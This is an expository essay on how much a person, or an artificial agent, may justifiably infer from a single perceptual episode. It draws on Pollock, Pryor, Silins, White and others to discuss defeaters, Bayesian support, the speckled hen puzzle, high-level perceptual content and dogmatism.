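# How Much Can Justifiably Be Inferred from a Single Perceptual Episode

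## The question, and the ideas needed to answer it

The epistemology of perception is the study of how the senses give people knowledge, or at least justified belief, about the world. Much of the literature concerns whether the senses can do this at all. A narrower question is how much a person may reasonably conclude from one perceptual episode, meaning a bounded stretch of perceiving such as a single glance, given what she already knew.

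A woman looks out of her window once, in the morning, and sees a wet street. From that one glance she might conclude that the street is wet, that it is not a dry street varnished to look wet, that it rained overnight, that the roofs are wet too, and that it often rains here. Most people would accept the first conclusion without thinking and hesitate over the last. The difficulty is explaining why, and deciding where between the two she should stop.

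The glance alone cannot settle this. In *Perceiving and Reasoning about a Changing World*, the philosopher John Pollock wrote that an agent's knowledge of the world "must be inferred from perception and background knowledge". He applied this to both people and artificial agents, and implemented his account in a reasoning program called OSCAR. He describes perception as a form of sampling that supplies "momentary snapshots of scattered nooks and crannies at disparate times", from which the agent has to reason to a coherent picture.

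Even a simple report of what someone has seen can depend on reasoning. In an example from Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning*, a man stands between two clock towers, reads 2:45 on one, turns round, reads 2:45 on the other, and reports that the clocks agree. He has assumed that the first clock did not jump while his back was turned. Pollock thinks that nobody could learn this assumption of stability from experience, because checking that things keep their properties means recognising them again later, and people recognise things largely by their properties. He therefore holds that a perception gives a reason to believe only that something is so at the time of the perception. The woman's glance gives her a reason to believe that the street is wet at seven. If she still believes it at five past, she is relying on the further assumption, safe enough but not something she saw, that streets do not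 dry in five minutes.

### Three senses of "how much"

"How much" can mean how many beliefs she gets from the glance, how far they go beyond what she saw, or how strongly the glance supports each one.

The number of inferences is easy to inflate. If the street is wet, then the street is wet or the Moon is made of cheese, and one can add such alternatives indefinitely. It is more interesting to ask how far an inference goes beyond what is seen. *Perceptual Experience and Perceptual Justification* (2015), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of someone in New York who sees a red traffic light and, knowing some traffic law, has justification to believe that cars might still be permitted to turn right. The light's appearance has nothing to do with turning right. The entry also includes a passage in which Descartes finds a similar gap in a much simpler belief.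 Looking from his window, he says that he sees men in the street, but he sees only hats and coats, which might cover automatic machines.

A belief that goes far beyond what a person sees can still have strong support. Someone who knows the traffic law well can be nearly as sure about the right turn as about the red light. There is, however, a tradeoff between the number of beliefs and the strength of their combined support. Suppose a person holds 100 independent beliefs and has justification of degree .99 for each. Pollock points out that if degrees of justification behave like probabilities, her justification for believing all 100 together is only .37. He takes this as a reason to deny that they behave like probabilities. He argues that a pollster who has carefully recorded 100 answers can surely report that 79 people preferred one product, even though each record might contain a mistake.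 The philosopher Henry Kyburg accepted the arithmetic and instead gave up the principle that a person who is justified in holding each of several beliefs is always justified in believing them all together.

The figure of .37 is probably wrong for a single glance, because it is correct only if the errors are independent, and mistakes within one glance tend to occur together. If a tinted pane gives the road a false colour, it does the same to the cars and the pavement. The chance that everything she took in is correct may therefore be much higher than .37, though a single fault can also make many of her beliefs false at once.

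### Experience, belief and justification

Having an experience is different from believing what it presents. The standard illustration, which appears in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Perception*, is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal. People who know about the illusion still see the lines as unequal but don't believe they are. Philosophers call the way an experience presents the world its content. If the woman's experience presents the street as wet, its content matches her belief. She would still have that experience if she knew about the varnish, but she wouldn't believe the street was wet.

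The next distinction concerns where a belief's justification comes from. In *The Skeptic and the Dogmatist*, James Pryor (2000) calls justification immediate when it does not rest on justification for believing anything else, and mediate, or inferential, when it does. In his example, a driver glances at the fuel gauge, sees "E" and thinks that he is out of petrol. His justification is inferential because it rests on his reason to believe that the gauge reads "E" and on what he knows about cars and gauges. This holds even if the thought came to him without any reasoning he could notice. Likewise, "it rained overnight" may occur to the woman the moment she sees the road, but her justification for believing it still depends on the road's being wet and on what she knows about rain.

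Immediate justification need not be strong. Pryor observes that a person can be wrong about her own motives, though she does not ordinarily work them out from evidence. A belief can also have both kinds of justification, as when the woman sees that the street is wet and also hears it from a neighbour.

The conflict between Pollock's phrase "must be inferred" and immediate justification is mostly verbal. Pollock counts the step from an experience to a belief about the world as an inference because people who look around them usually form beliefs about tables and trees, and form beliefs about their own experiences only when they turn their attention inward. But an experience is not a belief, so a belief that rested only on an experience would be immediately justified in Pryor's sense, even if the step were called an inference.

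Having good reason to believe something is also different from believing it for that reason. Epistemologists call the first propositional justification and the second doxastic justification, a distinction that Silva and Oliveira, in *Propositional Justification and Doxastic Justification*, trace to Roderick Firth in 1978. They discuss a case of two jurors who both know that the defendant had a motive, had threatened the victim, was at the scene according to several eyewitnesses, and left fingerprints on the weapon. One juror sees that these facts make guilt overwhelmingly likely. The other thinks they do only because of how she reads her tea leaves. Both have propositional justification for believing that the defendant is guilty, but only the first juror's belief is doxastically justified. The case is awkward for a simple account of the distinction because the second juror also bases her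 belief on the evidence, though she does so badly.

The distinction also affects the count of beliefs. Propositional justification does not require belief, so after one glance the woman may have it for many propositions she will never consider, though she may have only a handful of doxastically justified beliefs. When philosophers ask what an experience justifies, they usually mean propositional justification, as Pryor explicitly does.

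### Defeaters

Justification from perception is prima facie, meaning that it stands unless something defeats it. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the belief false. In an example from Kelp's *The Nature and Normativity of Defeat*, a fan who has checked the date of a concert several times learns that the band has cancelled. An undercutting defeater removes the evidence's support for the conclusion. In Kelp's example, a surface looks red to someone who then learns that a red light is shining on it. The surface may well be red, but its looking red is no longer a good reason to think so.

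Suppose the woman believes that it rained overnight. A weather station's record of a dry night would rebut her belief. News that a cleaning lorry sprayed the road at six would undercut it, since the road would then be wet whether or not it had rained. The news about the lorry does not weaken her belief that the street is wet, but news of the varnish would. A defeater applies to a particular step in the reasoning, so judging how much justification is lost requires knowing which beliefs depend on that step.

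Defeat also comes in degrees. In *Undercutting Defeat*, McGrath counts cases in which support shrinks without disappearing as defeat. Pollock's rule for such cases is that an agent who knows her eyes are less reliable than usual in the present conditions may still draw the conclusion, but with less confidence. Defeaters can themselves be defeated. If an ornithologist tells someone that not all swans are white, and a reliable friend then reports that the ornithologist is incompetent, the original reason for thinking that all swans are white is restored.

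It is less clear how close a defeater has to be to the person. Kelp notes that a stranger's remark in a distant place, which you have never heard, does not defeat your belief that your employer will pay you next month. Some philosophers think that information a person has not taken in can still defeat her justification. Kelp intends to argue for this, but grants that letters lying unopened on your desk are a doubtful case. Most agree that a false report can defeat justification. If the speaker was lying about the red light, the hearer has lost her justification even if she had no reason to suspect the lie.

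### Kinds of inference, and Bayes' rule

In a deductive inference, if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. An example is "The street is wet, so it is not a dry street with varnish on it." Nobody can reasonably give up that conclusion while keeping the premise. An inductive inference goes from observed cases to others, as when someone sees many white swans and concludes that all swans are white, or sees one wet morning and concludes that it often rains here. In an explanatory inference, someone accepts a hypothesis because it would explain the evidence better than its rivals would, as the woman does when she infers from the wet street that it rained overnight.

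Inductive and explanatory inferences both go beyond their premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on abduction, another name for explanatory inference, suggests that the appeal to explanation distinguishes the two. Someone who has seen many grey elephants and none of another colour may conclude that all elephants are grey either by simply generalising or because that would best explain what she has seen. The belief about the roofs takes two steps, from the street back to the rain and then from the rain to the roofs, and either may fail.

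Bayes' rule gives a measure of how much a piece of evidence supports a hypothesis. The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The rule then reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

With prior odds of 1 to 4 and a likelihood ratio of 20, the posterior odds are 5 to 1. The probability of the hypothesis has risen from 20% to about 83%.

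A large ratio does not by itself make a hypothesis probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives the example of an American picked at random from those alive on 1 January 2000. The hypothesis is that this person died during the year, and the evidence is that he or she was at least 75. About 57% of those who died were that old, compared with 5.6% of those who survived, so the ratio is about 10. But the probability of death rises from 0.9% to only 8.2%, because so few people died. "How strongly" is therefore ambiguous too. It can mean how much support the evidence adds, or how well supported the hypothesis is given all the evidence. A glance may add a great deal of support to a hypothesis that remains improbable, or almost none to one that was already practically certain.

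Background knowledge determines the prior odds and usually the likelihoods too. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, a blood test bears on a diagnosis only given assumptions about how each disorder affects the result. Similarly, a wet road is evidence about rain only for someone who has some idea of how rain affects roads.

Pollock thought it impossible to reason this way in general. A person with 300 beliefs would need about 10 to the power 90 conditional probabilities, one for each combination of beliefs that might be relevant to a question. That is more than the number of elementary particles in the universe, on the estimate he cites. This is a serious objection to Bayes' rule as an account of all of a person's reasoning, but a much weaker objection to using the rule to check a single inference, which requires only three numbers.

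### The order of the judgement

The first question is whether the woman's experience presented the street as wet or only as dark and shiny, because an early mistake carries through to whatever depends on it. The second is whether the experience is enough to justify her belief, as the view called dogmatism holds, or needs support from other things she has reason to believe. Her expectation of rain may also have shaped what she saw. Once she has a justified belief that the street is wet, she can deduce its consequences and look for the best explanation of why the street is wet. Some philosophers hold that trusting the senses is already an inference to the best explanation, which raises a doubt about the starting point. She can also generalise from the single case, but there is an upper limit on what one observation can show, and some conclusions within that limit will not be worth her time.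 The same questions apply to an artificial system that receives one camera image, and researchers can test which conclusions it actually draws.

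## Establishing what the experience presents

Philosophers usually specify the content of an experience by the conditions under which it would be accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Contents of Perception* compares this kind of content to what a newspaper story conveys rather than what a bucket holds. In one of its examples, someone looks into a mirror without realising it and sees a red fish that appears to be in front of her. The fish is actually behind her, so her experience is inaccurate whatever she believes.

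The content of an experience has to be established first because it determines which beliefs the experience alone can justify and which need something more. If the woman's experience at the window presents only a dark, shiny surface, then her belief that the street is wet is a conclusion that depends on her knowing what wet roads look like. Her belief that it rained overnight would then be two inferences from the experience instead of one.

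Some philosophers deny that experiences have accuracy conditions. Charles Travis describes an onlooker who sees Sid and Pia touch hands at the dinner table and takes them to be having an affair. In his view, the experience only put two people touching hands before her, and accuracy became an issue when she took the scene in a particular way. This view mostly restates the problem, because one still has to say which features of the scene were before her and which she added.

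### The speckled hen

Gilbert Ryle put a puzzle about this to A. J. Ayer, who held that a person who sees something is directly aware of an appearance of it. Roderick Chisholm published a paper on the puzzle in 1942. Someone glances at a speckled hen in good light and can tell at once that it has many speckles. Suppose 48 of them face her. If the appearance has 48 speckles and she is directly aware of it, it is odd that she cannot say how many there are. In a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *Certainty* (2024), Chisholm said the more serious problem was that people cannot reliably judge even "what we do notice". He did not think that she had overlooked some of the speckles.

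The speckled hen example was first used against the idea that people cannot be wrong about their own experiences, and Fantl and Howell, in *Sensations Swatches* (2003), still take it to suggest that people make mistakes about complicated mental images. More recent writers use it against the principle that an experience with a certain content justifies believing that content. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on perceptual justification presents the argument, the experience presents a definite number of speckles, but a belief in that number formed without counting seems no better than a guess. So an experience can present something without justifying belief in it.

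One reply is that the experience presents no definite number. An experience might present the hen as having many speckles without presenting how many, just as a newspaper can report that many people came to a meeting without giving a number. This seems strange only if one thinks of experience as a photograph, since a sharp photograph of the hen shows an exact number. In *Visual indeterminacy and the puzzle of the speckled hen*, Munton rejects this assumption, which she calls "pictorialist". She argues that vision often starts from uncertainty and can register a general property without registering any specific version of it.

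Michael Tye and Fred Dretske agree that the viewer does not see the hen as having a particular number of speckles, but disagree about why. Tye thinks that she sees all the speckles without seeing each one. Dretske thinks that she sees each one but is unaware that there are so many. Nanay (2009), in *How speckled is the hen?*, replies that it depends on the case, and illustrates this with a flock of geese. From very far away, a person sees a dark cloud and infers that it is a flock. From somewhat nearer, she sees dots too small and numerous to follow individually, as Tye describes. Nearer still, she can pick out and follow any goose but has no idea how many there are, as Dretske describes. If there are only five geese and they are close, she can see that there are five.

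Indeterminacy may not solve the puzzle in every case. George Sperling flashed a grid of letters at his subjects, then played a tone to indicate one row. They could report whichever row was indicated, but not the whole grid. Ned Block concludes that people experience more detail than they can report, though James Stazicker and Ian Phillips dispute his reading. If Block is right, the puzzle about speckles also arises for the letters.

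Perhaps, then, an experience justifies beliefs only about what the person attended to. In an experiment by Simons and Chabris, many people who were counting basketball passes failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit. If some of them nevertheless had an experience of the gorilla, and attention is necessary for justification, that experience gave them no reason to believe that a gorilla was there. Dretske's example of a friend's haircut suggests otherwise. The friend asks whether he looks different and you can't tell, although you may be seeing his hair exactly as it is. You seem to have evidence that you haven't noticed. In any case, attention alone does not solve the problem of the hen, because a viewer who can attend to any goose in the flock may still have no idea how many there are. She could count them by attending to each in turn, but that takes longer than a glance.

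Ernest Sosa, who revived the puzzle, compares large numbers with small ones. A person who glances at three speckles can justifiably believe that there are three. If both three and 48 can appear in an experience, their appearing there does not explain why she is justified in believing there are three but not in believing there are 48. Sosa's explanation is that people are reliable at telling three at a glance and unreliable at telling 48. His critics often agree that she must be able to recognise the number, but deny that recognition is simply a matter of reliability. They have found it hard to say what else it is. Silins points out in *The Significance of High-Level Content* that a brain in a vat that has experiences as of lemons might seem able to recognise lemons, though it is unreliable at judging whether lemons are present. He thinks it unclear how to explain that ability.

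On two other replies, the experience does include the exact number. Declan Smithies suggests that the viewer has propositional justification for believing "48" but cannot use it to form a doxastically justified belief. Others say that the experience supports "48", but that her knowledge of how badly people count at a glance defeats the support. This has the awkward consequence that a child who had not yet learned how badly she counts at a glance would be justified in believing "48". Sosa's comparison is the most useful for judging an actual glance, because we can apply it without settling whether the number was in the experience. If the woman sees puddles in the street, she may justifiably believe that there are two, or that there are a lot, but not that there are 31.

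### Dogs, swans and plastic bags

Suppose that Django, a neighbour's dog, crosses the street while the woman is looking. Conservatives about perceptual content think that her experience presents only such things as a brown shape with a certain outline in a certain place. Liberals think that it can also present the shape as a dog, and perhaps as Django. Silins calls content high-level if it goes beyond colour, shape and location. Tye, Dretske and Alex Byrne are among the conservatives, and Susanna Siegel, Christopher Peacocke and Tim Bayne are among the liberals.

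Liberals appeal to how learning changes the way things look. A neighbourhood looks different once a person has lived there, and a page of Russian looks different once a person has learned to read it, though the ink is the same. Some conservatives reply that light on the retina produces visual experience in a lawlike way, independently of what the person knows. A compromise view is that an expert and a novice looking at a northern bobwhite, a small American quail, may have the same visual sensation of colours and shapes, but only the expert has a further, non-sensory "seeming" that the bird is a bobwhite.

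In an example from Silins, a man walking round a lake is charmed by what he takes to be a swan, but it is a plastic bag. If his experience had the content "that is a swan", the experience itself was mistaken, and its content could not have been true, because no plastic bag could have been a swan. For a conservative, the experience may have been entirely accurate about a white, curved thing on the water, and the man went wrong in what he concluded from it.

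The choice also affects how many beliefs need no inference. On the conservative view, the woman's immediately justified beliefs might be that something brown is there and that it is moving to the left. The justification for her belief that it is a dog then depends on her having reason to think that things that look like that are dogs. On the liberal view, that belief may not need this further reason. Silins argues that if experiences immediately justify any beliefs about the outside world, and if they have high-level contents, then they immediately justify some high-level beliefs too. He does not claim to have shown that either condition holds.

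The liberal position does not follow from the fact that people do not notice themselves inferring that something is a dog, because a belief formed without conscious reasoning can still depend on background reasons for its justification. Silins shows this with an example in which he gives a friend the complete films of Lars von Trier, later sees the box in the friend's living room, still in its shrink wrap, and at once believes that the friend has not watched them. He does not consciously reason, but his justification depends on his reason to believe that people do not watch films that are still in the wrapper. Matthew McGrath argued in 2017 that recognising things by sight has a similar structure. A shopper who seems just to see that something is an avocado relies on her knowledge of what avocados look like.

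A better argument for the liberals uses the example of a plate of nachos. Someone looking at the plate may be far more confident that it holds nachos than of any detailed description of the triangles, cubes and circles in front of him. A conclusion cannot be better supported than the premises on which it wholly depends, so he has apparently not inferred "nachos" from the shapes. But Silins notes that the viewer could have relied on a much vaguer premise, that the thing looks like *this* and that things that look like this are nachos, and could be as sure of it as he is of the nachos.

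Elijah Chudnoff is stricter about hidden parts. He holds that when something hides part of a dog, the experience immediately justifies beliefs only about the visible part, and the viewer relies on what she knows about dogs for the rest. If she sees part of an unfamiliar blob, she has no such knowledge and so no justified belief about its full shape. This view would leave very few beliefs that need no inference, since every solid object hides its own back. In *Against the Very Idea of a Perceptual Belief*, Helton and Nanay (2023) accept that background knowledge often affects how the visual system fills in hidden parts, such as the parts of a cat behind a picket fence. Because this happens in nearly all everyday seeing, they conclude that there is no clean line between perceptual beliefs and others, and that beliefs are more or less perceptual. If they are right, we can't count exactly how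 many beliefs need no inference, though "that is a dog" is still closer to what the woman sees than "that dog has an owner".

### Learning to see red

Pollock and Oved, in *Vision, Knowledge, And The Mystery Link*, argue against the usual assumption, shared by conservatives and liberals, that vision presents colour. One of them had cataract surgery, in which a surgeon replaces the eye's clouded lens with an artificial one. Afterwards everything looked blue through that eye. The surgeon explained that this was normal, because the natural lens yellows with age and acts as a filter that people do not notice. After such an operation white things look blue and red things look purple, but in time the patient finds nothing unusual about them.

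Pollock and Oved argue that a yellowed lens changes how colours look, and that the brain does not fully correct for it. People with yellowed lenses are worse at telling blues from purples, so they have fewer distinct colour experiences in that range. How a colour looks also depends on the brightness of the light and on the background, and people with normal colour vision disagree about which green is neither bluish nor yellowish. They conclude that red things do not look the same to all people at all times. If there were a fixed "red look" and people relied on it, they would usually judge red things not to be red.

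They therefore distinguish what a person sees directly from what she recognises. The visual system represents one thing as being to the left of another, a surface as convex, or something as moving. It cannot represent a pot as coming from Amazonia, though an expert may recognise that it does. People also learn to recognise cats, which have no single look because they may be curled up or running, long-haired or short-haired. Similarly, each person has to learn how red things look to her, or at least adjust her recognition as her eyes change. On this account, judging "that is red" depends on recognition, as judging "that is a cat" does.

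Pollock and Oved hold that recognition takes a person straight from the experience to such a belief, without inferring it from beliefs about looks, though recognition depends on what amounts to a statistical summary of past cases. They cite people who reliably sort newborn chicks by sex on sight, usually with no idea how they do it. Someone who doesn't know what the difference is can't be reasoning from a belief about it. Both sides agree that the belief is only as good as the learning behind it, but McGrath would presumably say that this learning is also part of the justification.

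One objection to the argument about colour is that a brown table can look brown all over even though a painter would need several shades to paint it. Some philosophers say that experience presents the same brown differently in different places, in which case a colour could be part of the content without having one fixed look. But even on this view, something has to determine which looks count as presentations of brown for a particular viewer, and the case of the cataract patient shows that this can change.

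The problem affects comparisons of colour less. A yellow lens shifts all colours in much the same direction, so it preserves most similarities between them. Pollock and Oved therefore hold that vision represents similarity of colour between things seen at the same time. After one glance through a tinted window, the woman has better reason to believe that two parked cars are the same colour than that both are green.

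### Checking a particular belief

These disputes are unresolved, but they suggest some practical checks. One is whether the perceiver could have told this case from similar ones. She can tell three speckles from four, but not 48 from 47. If Django has a brother on the same street and she cannot tell them apart, she should conclude only that she sees "one of those two dogs". This check depends on her own ability in her actual surroundings. Silins imagines disguising himself so well as Michelle Obama that other guests at a party might confuse the two of them. He would not confuse them himself, so he can still recognise her. The woman also does not need to be able to tell a wet street from a varnished one, unless she has some reason to think that people varnish streets.

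It also matters whether she attended to the feature. If she was watching the dog and someone later asks her whether the parked car had its lights on, her answer may depend more on what parked cars are usually like than on what she saw. Beliefs about what was absent need particular care. The people who missed the gorilla could truthfully have said they noticed no gorilla, but would have been wrong to conclude that there was none.

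Finally, one can ask what an untrained observer would have reported from the same place. A novice reports a small brown bird where the expert reports a bobwhite, and the difference shows how much of the expert's belief depends on her training. Someone who doubts the belief should therefore ask how good she is at identifying quail. The difference does not show that she guessed, or even that she inferred the belief. If Pollock and Oved are right, the novice's report of "brown" also depends on learning, though of a kind nearly everyone shares. "The street is wet" falls between the two. Wetness has no single look, since water darkens asphalt and hardly changes glass. A visitor who had never seen a paved road might report only that the ground was dark and shiny, but the woman has seen that road in the rain many times.

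## Deciding whether the experience alone justifies belief

If the woman's experience presents the street as wet, that may be enough to justify her in believing it, or she may also need some reason to trust her eyes. Pollock, Pryor and Michael Huemer think the experience is enough. They hold that an experience as of p gives a person prima facie justification to believe p, without help from anything else she has reason to believe. Pryor's version is known as dogmatism. Huemer's version, phenomenal conservatism, covers whatever seems true to a person, whether through perception, memory or intuition. Moretti, in *The Bayesian Objection*, states phenomenal conservatism as the claim that if it seems to someone that p, she "thereby" has prima facie justification for believing p, where "thereby" means that the justification rests on the seeming alone.

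Dogmatists allow that an experience sometimes justifies a belief only with the help of background knowledge. Silins, in *Basic Justification and the Moorean Response to the Skeptic*, imagines someone with good reason to think that her experiences of grandfather clocks are all hallucinations that happen to match real clocks. When a clock appears to her, she can justifiably believe that one is there, but only because of what she knows about her hallucinations. Dogmatists can also deny that an experience justifies believing everything it presents. Silins points out that cases like the speckled hen bear on when experiences justify beliefs, whereas dogmatism is a view about how they justify them.

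### The case for the principle

The principle requires little of the perceiver. Suppose the woman's justification for believing that the street is wet depended partly on a reason to think that no evil demon was deceiving her. Her belief would then be doxastically justified only if she based it partly on that reason, and hardly anyone bases a belief about a street on thoughts about demons. Silins concludes that anyone who requires such a reason may have to say that most perceptual beliefs are badly founded, even if there are good reasons for them.

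He also compares perceptual beliefs with beliefs about one's own mind. Most philosophers allow that some beliefs about one's own mind are immediately justified, such as a person's belief that she wants some coffee. The possibility of error doesn't set perceptual beliefs apart, because people can also be mistaken about their own desires or motives.

Silins's last argument is about how we would answer someone who asked why the woman has any reason to think that the street is wet. "It looks wet to her" is a good answer, though both sides can accept it. "It looks wet to her, and she has good reason to think that no demon is deceiving her" sounds wrong to Silins, because the second half seems beside the point. This argument is weaker than the other two. Pryor's driver, asked why he thinks he is out of petrol, would mention the gauge and probably not add that gauges usually work, even though his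 justification depends on that.

Dogmatism also blocks a well-known argument for scepticism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Perception* sets out as follows. We are justified in our perceptual beliefs only if we have a good reason to think that appearances are accurate. But any reason we could give would itself depend on perception. For example, we are confident that nobody can yet feed a brain a complete set of false experiences, but we learned this by reading and looking around. So we have no good reason, and our perceptual beliefs are unjustified. A dogmatist rejects the first premise, that we need such a reason. Silins warns against counting this as support for dogmatism, since one can escape any argument by denying a premise, and this doesn't show that the premise is false.

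### Pollock's rules for an artificial agent

Pollock had to state the principle precisely enough for a program to follow. His rule, called PERCEPTION, is that having a percept at time t with the content P is a defeasible reason to believe that P is true at t. A percept is the last stage of perceiving before any belief forms. Without the reference to time, an agent that saw a traffic light as red and a minute later as green would have reasons for contradictory beliefs, and each reason would defeat the other. Because the rule includes the time, the agent can accept both beliefs and conclude that the light has changed.

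Each reason has a strength between 0 and 1, and Pollock matches strengths to probabilities:

probability = 0.5 × (strength + 1)

A strength of 0.98 corresponds to a probability of 0.99. A strength of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, because a source that is right half the time about whether something is so gives no reason to believe it.

Suppose that the agent knows that things that look red in the present lighting are red only 80% of the time. Under the rule PERCEPTUAL-RELIABILITY, this knowledge is an undercutting defeater, and the agent can no longer draw the conclusion at the usual strength. A further rule, DISCOUNTED-PERCEPTION, lets it draw the same conclusion at a lower strength, which it finds by running the formula backwards:

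strength = 2 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.6

The probability has fallen by about a fifth, but the strength has fallen by nearly two fifths. If the agent also knows that fog cuts its camera's reliability to 0.7, it has to use the lower figure, which gives a strength of 0.4. The exception is when conditions cancel out, as a bluish lamp and a yellowish window might. An agent that knows how reliable its camera is under both conditions together can use that figure instead.

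The rules need a restriction on what counts as a condition. Wearing rose-coloured glasses should weaken a person's belief that something is red, but having been born in the first second of the twentieth century should not. However, anyone born in that second also meets the condition of *either* having been born then *or* wearing rose-coloured glasses. Nearly everyone who meets this combined condition does so because of the glasses, so among them, looking red is a poor sign of being red. Without a restriction, a person's date of birth would therefore defeat her belief that a tomato is red. Pollock excludes such combinations by requiring that conditions be "projectible", but he admits that this word names the problem more than it solves it, and that nobody has a satisfactory account of the restriction.

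The agent can use PERCEPTION without knowing how reliable its camera is. But Pollock says that the strength of the rule should roughly match how reliable the agent's perceptual system is in the circumstances in which it normally works. In an artificial agent, the designer would presumably set this strength. The same strength applies to everything the agent perceives, so an agent that seems to see a zebra in the street starts with as strong a reason as one that seems to see a dog, and only what it knows about zebras and streets can make the two cases differ.

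### Views that ask for something else

Wright (2007), in *The Perils of Dogmatism*, defends the rival view that the woman needs some warrant for assuming that her experience is not misleading, but does not need evidence for it. He calls this rational, non-evidential warrant "entitlement." On a view like this, her eyes are like the driver's fuel gauge, from which he can learn something only if he may take for granted that it is working. According to Silins, Wright defends entitlement on broadly pragmatic grounds and treats it as permission for an attitude other than belief. Explanationists agree with Wright that she needs support from elsewhere, but think she gets it because real streets best explain her experiences.

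Reliabilists hold that a perceptual belief is justified if the process that produced it generally produces true beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an experience matters only as one link in a causal chain on theories that judge beliefs by their origins. Some reliabilists nevertheless agree with dogmatists that a person can learn that p from its appearing that p, without any earlier reason to think that her eyesight is reliable, as Jehle and Weatherson (2012) point out in *Dogmatism, Probability and Logical Uncertainty*. These reliabilists add that her eyesight must in fact be reliable.

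Pryor and a simple reliabilist would disagree about a person whose experiences match the woman's but are all false. Pryor would say that this person has the same justification as the woman. The reliabilist would say that this person has none, which many philosophers find hard to accept because the person has reasoned just as well as the woman. An engineer assessing a camera would probably side with the reliabilist.

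Tyler Burge's *Entitlement* uses "entitlement" to mean warrant without reason, and applies it to the perceptual belief itself, whereas Wright applies it to background assumptions. A belief has this warrant if it comes from a competence that tends, not by accident, to produce true beliefs of that sort, and this depends partly on facts outside the believer's mind. Burge thinks philosophers have made ordinary perceptual knowledge too intellectual, partly by demanding that it come with a defence against scepticism. Haddock's *A Dilemma for Dogmatism* argues against dogmatism that a person could not intelligibly take "it perceptually seems to me as if p" to be what justifies her in believing p. Burge's view avoids this objection because someone whose warrant involves no reason does not have to cite one.

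Burge adds that warrant depends on more than high probability. If someone knows that nine tenths of the balls in an urn are red, she is warranted in believing that the first ball drawn will be red, but even if she is right, she may not know it. If she sees the ball and it looks red, she ordinarily does know. On this view, seeing the ball can give her knowledge that the statistic does not, even where both would justify similar bets.

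Anil Gupta gives experience the smallest role. Berker (2011) explains in *Gupta's Gambit* that Gupta thinks a single experience entitles a person to a belief only if she is also entitled to a more general view of the world. Someone with ordinary views who seems to see a man in a green tie may conclude that the tie is green. Someone who believes that her epilepsy medicine has tinted her lenses yellow, so that blue things look green to her, may conclude from the same experience that the tie is blue. A solipsist, who thinks that only her own mind exists, may conclude only something about her sensations. In each case the person must be entitled to the view and not merely hold it, because otherwise someone could become a solipsist for silly reasons and still be entitled to the conclusions that followed.

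This creates a circle, because people seem to get their general views of the world largely from experience. Gupta's solution is to consider a sequence of experiences. A person brings her view to the first experience, revises it in light of what she concludes, and brings the revised view to the next. If rational people who began with different views would all end up with the same judgements, those judgements no longer depend on the view anyone started with. A single experience will rarely produce such agreement. Another solution, which Berker mentions but Gupta does not consider, is that people might be born with a little knowledge about the world and about how they perceive it.

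### White's objection

*Problems for Dogmatism* (White 2006) argues that an experience as of p justifies a person in believing p only if she has independent justification for rejecting the ways that experience could be misleading. She need not have thought of them, because White requires only propositional justification.

White's main example is a person looking at what might be fake hands. McBride (2017), in *A Puzzle for Dogmatism*, uses a table that looks red but might be white with red lights shining on it. Similarly, suppose a woman is about to look at a wall across the street. Before she looks, the probability that the wall is red is 0.19, and the probability that it is white but lit by a red lamp is 0.01. It would look red to her in both cases and not otherwise. She looks, and it looks red.

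| Possibility | Before she looks | After the wall looks red |
|---|---|---|
| The wall is red | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| The wall is white under red light | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| The wall is some other way and does not look red | 0.80 | 0 |

The look rules out the last row. The probabilities of the other two rows must now add up to 1, so each is five times what it was. The look has given the woman excellent evidence that the wall is red, but it has also made the trick lighting five times as probable. The probability that there is no trick has therefore fallen from 0.99 to 0.95, so the look cannot be what justifies her in denying the trick.

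There is a further consequence. If the wall is red, it is not a white wall under red light, so "the wall is red" can never be more probable than "there is no trick". And the look has just made "there is no trick" less probable than it was. So:

P(red, given the look) ≤ P(no trick, given the look) < P(no trick, before the look)

In the example, these figures are 0.95, 0.95 and 0.99. Looking therefore cannot make the woman more confident that the wall is red than she already was that there was no trick. Suppose she had thought red lamps so common that she gave the trick a probability of 0.4, the same as a red wall. After looking, she should be only 50% confident that the wall is red, and no change in her other probabilities could have raised that to 60%.

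These results do not depend on the specific numbers. Silins derives the first from Bayes' rule. If a hypothesis guarantees that she will have a particular experience, its probability after the experience is its earlier probability divided by the earlier probability of the experience. Dividing by a number below 1 gives a larger result, so the hypothesis becomes more probable unless it was impossible or the experience was already certain. Jehle and Weatherson prove a related result: learning that the wall looks red cannot raise the probability of "if the wall looks red, it is red". That conditional counts as true whenever the wall does not look red. Before she looked, such cases made up 0.80 of its 0.99 probability, and the experience ruled them out.

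The argument applies only to hypotheses that predict the experience. As Silins notes, the hypothesis that there are no physical objects does not predict that a wall will look red, or that anyone will be there to look at it. A vague suspicion that something is deceiving the perceiver does not predict the experience either. White's calculation therefore does not rule out using experience against these kinds of scepticism.

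### Replies to White

Silins accepts the calculation but not White's conclusion. If the look justifies the woman in believing that the wall is red, then perhaps she must also have independent justification for denying the trick. It doesn't follow that the first justification depends on the second. Whenever she has justification for believing that there is a wall, she also has justification for believing that all walls are walls, but the second justification plays no part in the first. Silins suggests that people may have justification by default for denying a trick, as long as they have no reason to suspect one. Her having no reason to suspect a trick could then help to explain both why she may deny it and why she may trust the look.

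Moretti objects that this makes the dogmatist's task much harder. It is easy to show that the perceiver has justification for believing that walls are walls, but harder to show that she has default justification for denying every trick anyone could think of. In *Liberalism and Conservatism in the Epistemology of Perceptual Belief* (2010), where liberalism means the view that some experiences justify beliefs immediately, Ram Neta argues that Silins has not explained why experience should justify a belief only in people who have independent justification for denying the trick, and that the best explanation commits us to Wright's view. He seems to have a point, since a lack of reasons to suspect a trick explains why nothing defeats her belief, but does not obviously give her a reason to think there is no trick. The dispute matters little for judging how much a look supports, however, because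 Silins and White both accept the ceiling, even though they disagree about where the support comes from.

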